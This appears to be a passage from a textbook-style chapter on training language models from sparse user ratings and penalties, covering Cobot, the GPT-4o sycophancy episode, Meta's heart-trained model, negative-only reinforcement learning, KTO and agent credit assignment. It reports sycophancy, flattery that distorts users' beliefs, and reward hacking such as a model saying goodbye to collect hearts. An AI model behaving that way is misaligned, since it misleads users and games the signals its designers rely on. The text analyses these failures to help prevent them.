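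## Ratings from users of chat systems

Most users of a chat system never rate a reply, whereas the coffee robot's owner tastes every cup. The system's designers therefore have to learn from the few users who do give ratings. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) describes an early example.

### Cobot and its users

LambdaMOO is a text-based virtual world where people move between rooms, talk, and type commands such as "hug" to act on one another. A program called Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, which usually held five to twenty users. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as staying silent, bringing up sports or politics, commenting on the mood in the room, introducing two users, or starting a "roll call", a local word game in which everyone who agrees with a phrase joins in. Users could type "reward" or "punish" in response. Cobot also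 counted a hug as weaker praise and a spank as a weaker sanction.

Over five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and users responded to 3,171 of them, or about 5 per cent. Of the 254 people who responded, 218 did so 20 times or fewer and 15 did so at least 50 times. User M responded to 594 actions, nearly a fifth of those that drew a response. Isbell and colleagues do not count rewards and punishments separately, so the balance between them is unclear.

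Cobot's designers had expected a few people to give much of the feedback, so Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room. User M liked roll calls, and her policy chose them 99 per cent of the time. Cobot started more roll calls when she came in and went back to a more even mix when she left. A single policy trained on everyone's feedback would probably have applied her preference to the whole room. However, most users gave too little feedback to show a preference, so their policies stayed close to random.

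Cobot's average reward fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues attribute this to users growing bored with actions they had once enjoyed and to satisfied users no longer responding. User M and another dedicated trainer responded less and less, even though Cobot was learning to do what they wanted. A designer who judged Cobot by its average reward would have concluded that it was getting worse. Satisfied users also tended to let the occasional mistake pass, which the advantage model does not predict.

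### How often people rate current assistants

Users of current assistants respond even less often. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1 per cent of replies from Meta's chatbot get a Love reaction, a heart that users can put on a reply. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6 per cent. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that users of a web tool that comments on research papers voted on about 2.5 per cent of the comments.

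People also show what they think of a reply in their next message, for example by writing "Thanks, that fixed the build error". Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the developers' follow-up messages and found praise or complaints in about 8 per cent of all turns, more than 13 times as many as the developers rated.

The balance between praise and complaints differs widely between products. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, reports this balance for a sample of 563,612 thumbs ratings. For ChatGPT, eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports the results of an automatic classifier applied to follow-up messages.

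| Product | Signal | Positive to negative |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Thumbs, October 2024 to November 2025 | 4 to 1 |
| Paper-review tool | Votes on single comments | 1.4 to 1 |
| ChatGPT | Follow-up messages, mid-2025 | More than 4 to 1 |
| Google's coding assistant | Follow-up messages, spring 2025 | 1 to 7 |

Follow-up messages lean towards praise for ChatGPT and towards criticism for Google's assistant. The subject of the conversation explains part of this difference. Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?* reports a ratio of positive to negative messages above 7 when people were expressing themselves, 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for multimedia. But even technical help leaned towards praise. Nam and colleagues suggest that developers have to point out a fault to get a better answer, while praise gets them nothing. That should also be true of ChatGPT, so the two classifiers may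 differ in which messages they count as positive rather than neutral.

The 1-to-7 ratio is also rough. When Nam and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they disagreed with about a quarter of the "neutral" labels. The classifier labelled 75 per cent of all turns neutral, so it may have missed more praise and complaints than it found.

Some praise in users' later messages is unrelated to the quality of the model's responses. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined two public collections of chats and found users who praised a model to encourage it to carry out harmful tasks. In one of the collections, the requests that drew praise or complaints were also slightly worse than randomly chosen ones. A system trained only on chats with feedback would therefore learn from an unrepresentative set of requests.

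Written complaints are still useful, though an automatic judge's ratings may not reflect this. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), language models revised replies with or without the user's feedback. The revisions made with feedback fixed the targeted problem more often. Yet when another language model compared the two revisions as a whole, it mostly preferred the one made without feedback, so a designer who relied on this judge alone would conclude that feedback makes replies worse. Using the feedback may have lowered the quality of the rest of the reply, or the judge may have given too little weight to the problem that mattered to the user.

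### What the share of thumbs-up hides

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 replies, of which 8,000 are good and 2,000 are bad. Users rate 1 per cent of the good replies and 5 per cent of the bad ones, and every rating is accurate. The designers receive 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down. Only 44 per cent of the ratings are positive, although 80 per cent of the replies are good.

The ratio of positive to negative ratings is the ratio of good to bad replies, multiplied by how much more often users rate good ones:

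80/100 = (8,000/2,000) × (0.01/0.05) = 0.8

Inverse-probability weighting reverses this. It divides each rating by the probability that a user would have rated a reply of that kind. A thumbs-up then stands for 1/0.01 = 100 replies and a thumbs-down for 1/0.05 = 20:

80 × 100 = 8,000

100 × 20 = 2,000

The weighted share of positive ratings is 8,000 out of 10,000, which is 80 per cent again. The designers only need the ratio of the two probabilities to recover the share, so weights of 5 and 1 would give the same answer.

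Without that ratio, the share of thumbs-up is a poor measure of quality. In the Claude sample, 79.8 per cent of the ratings were positive. If users were five times as likely to rate a bad reply as a good one, about 95 per cent of replies were good. If the reverse was true, only 44 per cent were. The monthly share of positive ratings rose from 72.8 per cent in December 2024 to 83.7 per cent in October 2025. Better replies could explain the rise, but so could a change in who rates and what they rate.

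### Why the probabilities are hard to learn

The designers know how many replies got a thumbs-up, but to work out what share of good replies this represents, they would have to know how many of the unrated replies were good. Each row of this table would produce the same 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down from 10,000 replies:

| Good replies | Share of good replies that users rate | Share of bad replies that users rate |
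|---|---|---|
| 44% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 1% | 5% |
| 95% | 0.84% | 20% |

To find the right row, designers need judgments of replies that nobody chose to rate. They could pay people to judge 500 randomly chosen replies, which would estimate the share of good ones to within about 3.5 percentage points. But paid judges may not want the same things as users, which is why Han and colleagues used users' own reactions. Designers could also ask randomly chosen users for a rating, but the ratings would again come only from those who felt like answering.

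A single pair of probabilities isn't enough either, because the rates vary with the person and the topic. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Suppose users rate only one in 10,000 good answers about tax. A thumbs-up on such an answer would then get the weight of 10,000 replies, and one accidental click could outweigh a hundred ordinary ratings. Capping the weights would reduce the effect of such mistakes but bring back some of the bias.

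Weighting the ratings cannot help where the probability of a rating is zero. I-SABL could estimate one trainer's habits from her responses, but many users never respond, and some stop using the system. In the Google study, developers who stopped using the assistant had tended to send more negative messages beforehand. The correlation was weak (r = 0.15), but it suggests that the people missing from later ratings are less satisfied than those who stayed.

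### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Weighting corrects for which replies users rate, but it cannot help when users approve of something that is bad for them. This was part of the problem with an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update, which the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

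OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, and it also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small shift in weights can be enough to change which reply wins. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.3 and 0.6. These numbers are only an illustration:

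| Weight on the thumbs signal | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.53 |

The designers might test the thumbs signal at 20 per cent and see no harm. If another change then slightly weakens the main signal, training starts to favour flattery.

OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. That trial was measured partly by thumbs ratings, so it shared some of the training signal's bias. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well. It now calls this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. It began restoring the previous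 version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

The account doesn't establish how much of this the thumbs data caused. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and gives neither the weights nor a comparison with the same update without the thumbs signal. It says only that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and that this probably amplified the shift.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would avoid rewarding replies that please a user briefly but harm her later. But it makes credit assignment harder, because a user who is dissatisfied after a month may have read hundreds of replies.

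*Who's in Charge?* provides separate evidence that approval can reward harmful replies. The study used a classifier to find conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-up than average, and the share was also above average when there were signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgments and then, in many cases, expressed regret. Users who have adopted a false belief usually haven't noticed the harm, so they can't object to it.

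These ratings do not show how the same users would have rated a better reply. The study also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score replies in training, which is meant to favor honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. On 360 artificial prompts, choosing the replies with the highest scores had little effect on the rate of distorting replies. Other training signals can therefore offset the bias in raw ratings, although here they did not reduce the harmful replies by much.

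### Training on hearts

Han and colleagues at Meta trained a model with praise as the only feedback. They labelled each of a million replies from the company's chatbot 1 if the user had put a heart on it and 0 if not. A reply the user hated and a good reply she read without reacting to it both got a 0. Because hearts are rare, the researchers oversampled the replies with hearts until these made up a tenth of the data.

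They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that getting more hearts would keep more users. The resulting model predicted hearts well. Its average scores for ten versions of the chatbot correlated strongly with the changes in the rate of hearts when real users tried those versions (r = 0.95).

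Han and colleagues then trained Meta's language model Llama 3 on three reward signals: helpfulness, safety and the predicted chance of a heart. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied only the weight on hearts. Each version answered about a million prompts from users:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
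| Change in the helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent gain means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. Even a large test is imprecise when feedback is this sparse. For the moderate version, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain runs from less than 1 per cent to 19 per cent.

The helpfulness score comes from a model trained on expert judgments, so the table doesn't show whether users found the replies less helpful. Still, Han and colleagues describe the 28 per cent gain as achieved "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16 per cent fall in the helpfulness score. The safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both versions.

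The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and the model started ending conversations. Users often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant chat, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

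When users rate some kinds of reply more often than others, the learner has an incentive to produce those kinds. Suppose a correct answer about tax and a warm goodbye are equally good, but users give the tax answer a heart once in 5,000 times and the goodbye once in 500. A learner that counts silence as zero assigns the goodbye ten times the value. Inverse-probability weighting would make them equal again, but the designers would first have to know that the extra hearts reflect the occasion and not a better reply, which they can't tell from the record of hearts alone.

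The model that predicted hearts also sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because users seldom put a heart on a refusal. Filtering unsafe conversations out of its training data helped only slightly, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety signal instead. They limited the weight on hearts to stop the goodbyes. They also suggest, but did not test, counting hearts only for replies that already score highly on helpfulness, which should permit a goodbye when the user is leaving but not in the middle of a question.

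### Too many complaints or too much praise

A uniform imbalance does little harm when a learner only compares attempts to answer the same question. If users rate 1 per cent of good answers and 5 per cent of bad ones, an answer that is more likely to be good still has the higher expected score. The imbalance does harm when the system can do something that users rarely rate.

Suppose the system counts a thumbs-up as +1, a thumbs-down as −1 and silence as 0. It can attempt an answer, which is good with probability x, or write something vague that nobody rates. The attempt has an expected score of

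0.01x − 0.05(1 − x)

This is above zero only if x is more than 5/6, so a system that maximises its score will be vague unless it is at least 83 per cent sure of a good answer. With the opposite habit of rating, it will bluff:

| Good replies rated | Bad replies rated | Attempts an answer if the chance of a good one is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 83% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 1% | 17% |

With the correct inverse-probability weights, the threshold is 50 per cent in every row. Whether bluffing is worse than vagueness depends on the subject. A confident wrong answer about medicine can do far more damage than an unhelpful one, while a poor suggestion for a birthday poem does almost no harm.

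The failures at OpenAI and Meta were both in the direction of pleasing users, and excess praise is probably harder to detect than excess complaints. When a system attracts too many complaints, its poor ratings give someone a reason to investigate, and the complaints can help to locate the fault. In the paper-review tool, a language model sorted the 283 down-voted comments by likely reason and classed 71 per cent as false alarms, trivial points or unreasonable demands for detail. At OpenAI, however, the favourable response from users was a reason to release the update.

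## Training language models mostly on penalties

If users mostly complain, a designer could try to train a language model on the complaints alone. A complaint shows that a reply was bad, but not what the model should have written instead. Researchers have mainly studied this kind of training on mathematics and programming problems, where a program checks every answer. The results may not carry over to feedback from users, who rate few replies and sometimes rate them wrongly.

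### One penalty and one reward

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive how a penalty changes the logits. If the model writes token y and the checker rejects the answer, then with a step size of 1:

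change in the logit of y = −π(y) · (1 − π(y))

change in the logit of any other token v = π(v) · π(y)

Here π is the probability of a token. A reward has the same effect with the signs reversed.

Suppose the model has only three tokens to choose from, with probabilities of 0.7 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C. It writes A and receives a penalty. The logit of A falls by 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while that of B rises by 0.14 and that of C by 0.07. To get the new probabilities, we multiply each old one by the exponential of its change:

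A: 0.7 × e^(−0.21) = 0.5674

B: 0.2 × e^(0.14) = 0.2301

C: 0.1 × e^(0.07) = 0.1073

These add up to about 0.905, and dividing by that total gives the second row of this table. The other rows follow in the same way:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| One penalty on A | 62.7% | 25.4% | 11.9% |
| One reward for A | 76.4% | 15.4% | 8.2% |
| One reward for B | 64.7% | 24.9% | 10.4% |
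| One penalty on C | 71.8% | 19.5% | 8.7% |
| Ten penalties on A | 10% | 75% | 15% |

The reward for A raises its probability and lowers those of B and C, even if one of them would also have led to a correct answer. The penalty on A spreads the freed probability over B and C, and B gets the larger share because it was already more likely than C. B gains slightly more from one penalty on A than from one reward of its own.

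After ten penalties on A, the model is about five times as likely to write B as C, up from twice as likely, although the penalties gave no evidence for B over C. Bayes' rule would have kept the ratio at two to one, so this kind of training exaggerates the model's existing preferences.

Every token in a rejected answer receives the penalty, including ordinary words that did not make the answer bad. The rule limits the damage to tokens the model gave a high probability. If that probability was 99 per cent, the logit falls by only 0.0099, about a twentieth of the change for A. In practice, the size of each step also depends on the token's probability when the model wrote the answer, but the direction is the same.

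### Penalties alone on mathematics problems

Zhu and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. The models wrote eight answers to each problem, and the checker scored each answer +1 if it was correct or −1 if it was wrong. Some versions learned only from correct answers and others only from wrong ones. The researchers compared these versions with ones trained using PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), two standard methods that learn from both, and using their own method, which gives rewards a tenth of the weight of penalties.

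They then tested the models on other MATH problems and on problems from two competitions, AIME 2025 and AMC23. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once in one attempt or in 256:

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
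| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, rewards at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on penalties alone raised the first-attempt score on MATH by 12.5 points, compared with 13.4 for the best methods. Training on rewards alone also raised the first-attempt score, but with 256 attempts the model did worse than before training because its answers had become too similar. The AIME results for 256 attempts are less reliable because that test has only 30 problems, and the gap between 53.3 and 46.7 per cent is two problems.

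The untrained model already solved 96.9 per cent of the MATH problems within 256 attempts, so the penalties only had to make its wrong answers less likely. The results for Qwen3-4B fit this account too. The researchers switched off its "thinking" mode, and after training on penalties alone it solved 94.0 per cent of MATH problems on the first attempt. With that mode on, it could already solve 94.5 per cent before the training.

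*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that specifying what to avoid is more efficient than specifying good responses, because errors can be listed, whereas good responses depend on context. That description fits mathematics badly, since a problem with one right answer has endless wrong ones. Penalties worked in mathematics because the model gave substantial probability to only a few of the wrong answers.

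Zhu and colleagues' explanation may also apply only when models are trained on penalties alone. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked at intervals during training whether the next update would make the fully trained model's replies more likely. Penalties consistently had this effect when models were trained only to avoid certain replies, but in PPO and GRPO the penalties worked against the rewards. Wang and colleagues suggest that this keeps the model exploring, but it means a designer can't assume the penalties themselves lead to better answers.

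### Models that penalties damaged

Zhu and colleagues found that models trained only on penalties got noticeably worse after hundreds of training steps. This decline did not happen when they included rewards at a tenth of the weight.

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained three models on penalties alone, and only Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily. Even that model did better with both rewards and penalties. A DeepSeek model that had already learned from examples how to reason got worse with either signal alone. The third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, made no steady progress on penalties and ended up writing garbled characters. Tang and colleagues explain that repeated penalties kept moving probability away from likely tokens, which made irrelevant ones more likely. The example with three tokens doesn't show this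 problem because it has no irrelevant tokens.

When trained on rewards alone, Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess answers without working them out. Tang and colleagues varied the relative weight of rewards and penalties when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and got the best results when rewards had half the weight of penalties.

Other researchers recommend giving penalties less weight than rewards. The disagreement depends largely on which model wrote the wrong answers. In the experiments by Zhu and Tang, the model learned from its own recent answers. Once it had learned to avoid a token, it rarely wrote that token again, so the penalties on it stopped. If training instead uses stored answers from an older model, the same mistake can be penalized repeatedly. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that a simple learner then keeps lowering the logits of the penalized tokens without limit.

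Penalising a token can make a model more certain of its most likely token, whether or not that token is right. In the simple method, the penalty doesn't shrink as a token becomes unlikely. Suppose a model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, and a stored answer contains C. One penalty lowers the logit of C by 0.9 and raises those of A and B by 0.7 and 0.2. The probability of A rises to 83 per cent, while that of B falls to 14 per cent even though B wasn't penalised. *BAPO* (2025) reports a similar effect in practice, with performance falling and answers losing variety faster when training included more penalties on unlikely tokens.

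Leaving unlikely tokens out of training may not prevent collapse. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), training still collapsed when the researchers ignored penalties on these tokens, but not when they ignored the text that came after them. The current model would hardly ever write the words that lead up to that text.

AsymRE, a method from Meta, handles old answers by changing the baseline, the number that the learner subtracts from each score. If right answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and half are right, then using the average as the baseline gives a right answer +0.5 and a wrong one −0.5. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes AsymRE as lowering the baseline. Lowering it by 0.2 would change the values to +0.7 and −0.3. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the rationale that failures from another policy are not particularly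 worth learning from.

Designers can also limit the size of individual penalties. *Rewards as Labels* (2026) proposes this because a few wrong answers can otherwise dominate an update, and *S³-R1* (2026) uses a cap when training a model to search for information. But limiting penalties also makes the model learn less from its mistakes.

*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that penalizing wrong answers can stop correct ones from becoming more likely, or even make them less likely. The clearest case is when a right and a wrong answer share most of their text, because penalizing the wrong one also affects the right one.

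It can also be hard to tell whether a penalty caused a collapse. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) tested an extra penalty on long wrong answers. Training collapsed at all three penalty strengths, and the model's reasoning became very short. But one run without the extra penalty also collapsed.

### When every attempt is wrong

GRPO avoids an excess of penalties by comparing answers to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four of 16 answers are right, each right answer's score becomes +1.73 and each wrong one's becomes −0.58, so the total reward equals the total penalty. If all 16 are wrong, every score becomes zero and the model learns nothing from that group. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) found that nearly 45 per cent of groups were entirely wrong early in training and about 35 per cent at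 the end.

That paper treats these groups as wasted computation and looks for a way to learn from them. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, deliberately ignore them, arguing that if every attempt failed, lowering the probability of those attempts doesn't indicate which other attempts should become more likely.

Some checkers can reject an answer but not confirm one. For example, a program that fails a test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still contain a bug. About a fifth of the programs that passed the public tests in a collection called CodeContests were wrong, as were about two thirds in another collection. Rewarding every program that passes would therefore reinforce many mistakes.

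Their method, NOPO, penalises only the failures and gives no reward for passing. It multiplies each penalty by the share of the group that passed, so with four passes out of 16 the penalty has a quarter of its full strength. The penalty also shrinks once an answer has become less likely than it was under the model before training. These are the percentages of CodeContests problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once:

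| Training | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 38 | 51 |
| GRPO | 37 | 42 | 49 |
| NOPO | 27 | 46 | 67 |

For a user who sees a single answer, GRPO was clearly better, even though it rewarded some wrong programs. Xu and colleagues emphasise the results with many attempts, but a user with 512 programs still has to find the right one, and the method is meant for cases where no checker can identify it.

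### KTO and separate good and bad labels

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) is an earlier method that learns from a fixed collection of replies, each with its own label of good or bad, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed it as an alternative to methods such as DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which need pairs of replies to the same prompt and a judgment of which is better.

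The method first measures how much more likely a reply has become since the start of this training:

r = ln [π(reply) / π_ref(reply)]

π_ref is the probability under the model before this training. The losses, which training tries to make small, are:

loss for a good reply = λ_D · [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

loss for a bad reply = λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, and β controls how quickly it flattens. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much good and bad replies count, respectively.

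The reference point z₀ is the average of r over replies the model would write, and it measures how far the model as a whole has moved. Calculating this average exactly would be slow, so KTO matches prompts with replies to other prompts in the same batch, averages r over these mismatched pairs, and uses zero if the result is negative. A good reply reduces the loss only to the extent that its r exceeds z₀. The idea of a reference point comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge gains and losses relative to one.

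The S-shaped curve stops penalties from growing without limit. With β = 0.1 and both weights at 1, the loss for a bad reply changes by 0.025 per unit of r when r equals z₀, but by less than 0.001 when r is 50 below it. The curve also flattens for a good reply to which the model assigns a very low probability. This flattening protects the model from wrong labels, but it can also keep the model from learning from difficult examples it needs. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the curve with a straight line, the model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 52.6 to 6.1.

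If there are n_D good and n_U bad replies, they recommend choosing the weights so that

1 ≤ (λ_D · n_D) / (λ_U · n_U) ≤ 1.5

If the data has one good reply for every ten bad ones, each good reply should therefore count 10 to 15 times as much as each bad one. In the earlier example of user ratings, with 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, a good reply should count 1.25 to 1.88 times as much.

KTO's class weights do not correct for which replies users choose to rate. In that example, inverse-probability weighting restored the true ratio of four good replies to one bad one. KTO's rule would set the weighted ratio between 1 and 1.5 regardless of the true ratio, because it is meant to keep the larger class from dominating training.

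To test the rule, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90 per cent of the good replies used to train Llama-7B and gave each remaining one a weight of 13.33. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model still did better than one trained with DPO on all the pairs. This is encouraging for designers who receive mostly complaints, but the "bad" replies had only lost a comparison with another reply, so many may have been acceptable. The test also kept some good replies, and no choice of weights can satisfy the rule when there are none. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024) presents a different method that can learn when only one kind of feedback is available.

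The weights can greatly affect performance. In another experiment with equal numbers of good and bad replies, halving the weight on good replies lowered the score on the hard reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 30.5, while doubling it instead lowered the score to 45.3. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that bad replies might deserve more weight when the aim is to avoid harm, such as toxic language.

*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) later adapted KTO to image-generating models, and *MR-Align* (2025) used it to make reasoning models more factual. *MR-Align* describes KTO as robust to unequal numbers of positive and negative labels, but the direct evidence for this still seems to come mainly from the original KTO experiments. For mathematics and code, GRPO and similar methods have become standard because a checker can score every new answer the model writes.

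### How much a "no" conveys

Suppose exactly one of several alternatives is right, and the feedback is reliable. We can measure how much a response tells the learner as −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability that the learner gave to that response beforehand. If all the alternatives seem equally likely, a response to one of them conveys:

| Number of alternatives | "No" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
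| 10 | 0.15 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.0014 bits | 10 bits |

A "no" is as informative as a "yes" when there are only two alternatives, because it leaves only the other one. It gives almost no information when there are a thousand, and a learner that tried them one by one would get about 500 "no"s on average before finding the right one.

A language model seldom assigns equal probability to all its options, so penalties can teach it more than the bottom row suggests. If it gives A a probability of 70 per cent, a "no" to A conveys 1.7 bits and a "yes" only 0.5, because the "yes" was more likely. These figures don't depend on the number of other options, but how much the model still has to learn does. If the only others are B at 20 per cent and C at 10, the "no" raises B's probability to two in three. If the other 30 per cent is spread evenly over 3,000 answers, each rises from 0.01 to 0.03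 per cent, and the model still has almost no information about which is right.

How much a model learns from a penalty also depends on which answer is penalised. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that near misses teach a model more than random wrong answers, and trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning. If a model gave an answer only a 0.1 per cent chance of being right, learning that it is wrong provides about 0.0014 bits of information.

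A "no" is therefore very informative when the coffee robot has just asked its owner whether she takes sugar. A thumbs-down on a birthday poem rules out only that poem among countless possible ones, unless the model can guess what the user disliked about it.

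## Long agent tasks scored once at the end

When a checker rejects the answer to a mathematics problem, the penalty applies to one reply, but a language-model agent writes many replies before it gets a score. In each turn, the agent writes some reasoning and a command, such as a web search or a file edit, and the environment returns a result.

Suppose an agent spends 50 turns trying to repair a fault in a company's billing program. In turn 12, it assumes that the dates in one column start with the day, when they start with the month. Every later change builds on this mistake, and the program fails its final test. The outcome reward is 0, whereas a working program would have earned 1.

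If two of eight attempts at this task succeed, GRPO compares the attempts with each other and gives each success an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. All 50 turns of the failed attempt therefore get −0.58, including the 11 sensible turns before the mistake and the 38 competent ones after it.

This shared blame carries some information. The eight scores add up to zero, so a turn that appears in all eight attempts is neither encouraged nor discouraged overall, while a mistake that appears only in failures is always penalised. With enough attempts, a learner could find the misread date. But long attempts rarely have turns in common, so undeserved blame takes a long time to cancel out. If each of an attempt's 50 turns has an independent 2 per cent chance of containing a fatal mistake, the agent succeeds in 36 per cent of attempts. A failed attempt contains 1.6 mistakes on average, so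 about 48 of its turns get a penalty they don't deserve.

Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Environmental Feedback* that when an attempt succeeds, spreading the final reward over all its steps also reinforces the useless ones.

### How long the tasks are

Agent runs typically last from 10 to more than 100 turns, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang's (2026) survey of credit assignment for language models. In one software-repair set-up, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

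METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, uses human working time instead. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. In May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put this at at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reports that researchers dispute whether such results carry over to messier work outside benchmarks. The time horizon also doesn't measure how many turns an agent takes, which is what matters for credit assignment.

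### Spreading one score over the words

One correction starts from a reward model, which is usually trained on people's comparisons of complete answers and gives each new answer a single score. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, apply the same model to every beginning of the answer and reward each token by the change it makes:

reward for a token = score up to and including the token − score just before it

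The paper's example is the question of whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse, with an answer that starts with "Yes" and scores 0.8. With made-up intermediate scores, the question alone might get 0.1, the question plus "Yes" 0.7, and the question plus the full answer 0.8. The credit for each part is the increase in score, so "Yes" gets 0.6 and the remaining words together get 0.1. Ordinary training would assign the whole 0.8 to the end of the answer.

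The token rewards add up to the final score minus the score for the question alone. The question's score is the same for every answer, so the method doesn't change which answer is best. It also needs no further training of the reward model.

However, a reward model trained on complete answers may score half a sentence unreliably. Li and colleagues report consistent improvements in question answering and summarising, but they relied on reward scores and GPT-4's judgments, so we don't know whether people would have preferred the new answers. They also tested an earlier method that divides the score according to the reward model's attention weights, an internal measure of each token's importance. In question answering, this did worse than leaving the score at the end. They tested RED on single answers. To use it on the billing task, a reward model would have to judge a half-repaired program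 50 times.

### Scoring each step

A designer can also train a model to score individual steps. People can label the steps it learns from, or the designer can let the agent continue several times from the end of each turn and count the successes. If five of eight continuations succeed from the end of turn 11 and none from the end of turn 12, the mistake is probably in turn 12. With eight continuations per turn, a 50-turn run requires 400.

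The continuations also have to start from the same situation. Zhang warns that feeding the earlier text back to a model does not restore the environment. An agent that has sent an email or deleted a file cannot simply start again from the previous turn.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *TRACE* that a trained scorer's scores may drift away from whether the final answer is right. Huo and colleagues note that designers typically have to train a scorer for each new environment, and they use the environment's own replies instead. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, their method counts "Nothing happens" against an action and replies such as "You pick up …" in its favour. It also marks down an action that follows a series of failed ones. The method uses few resources, but it also counts picking up the wrong object as progress.

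### How TRACE assigns credit

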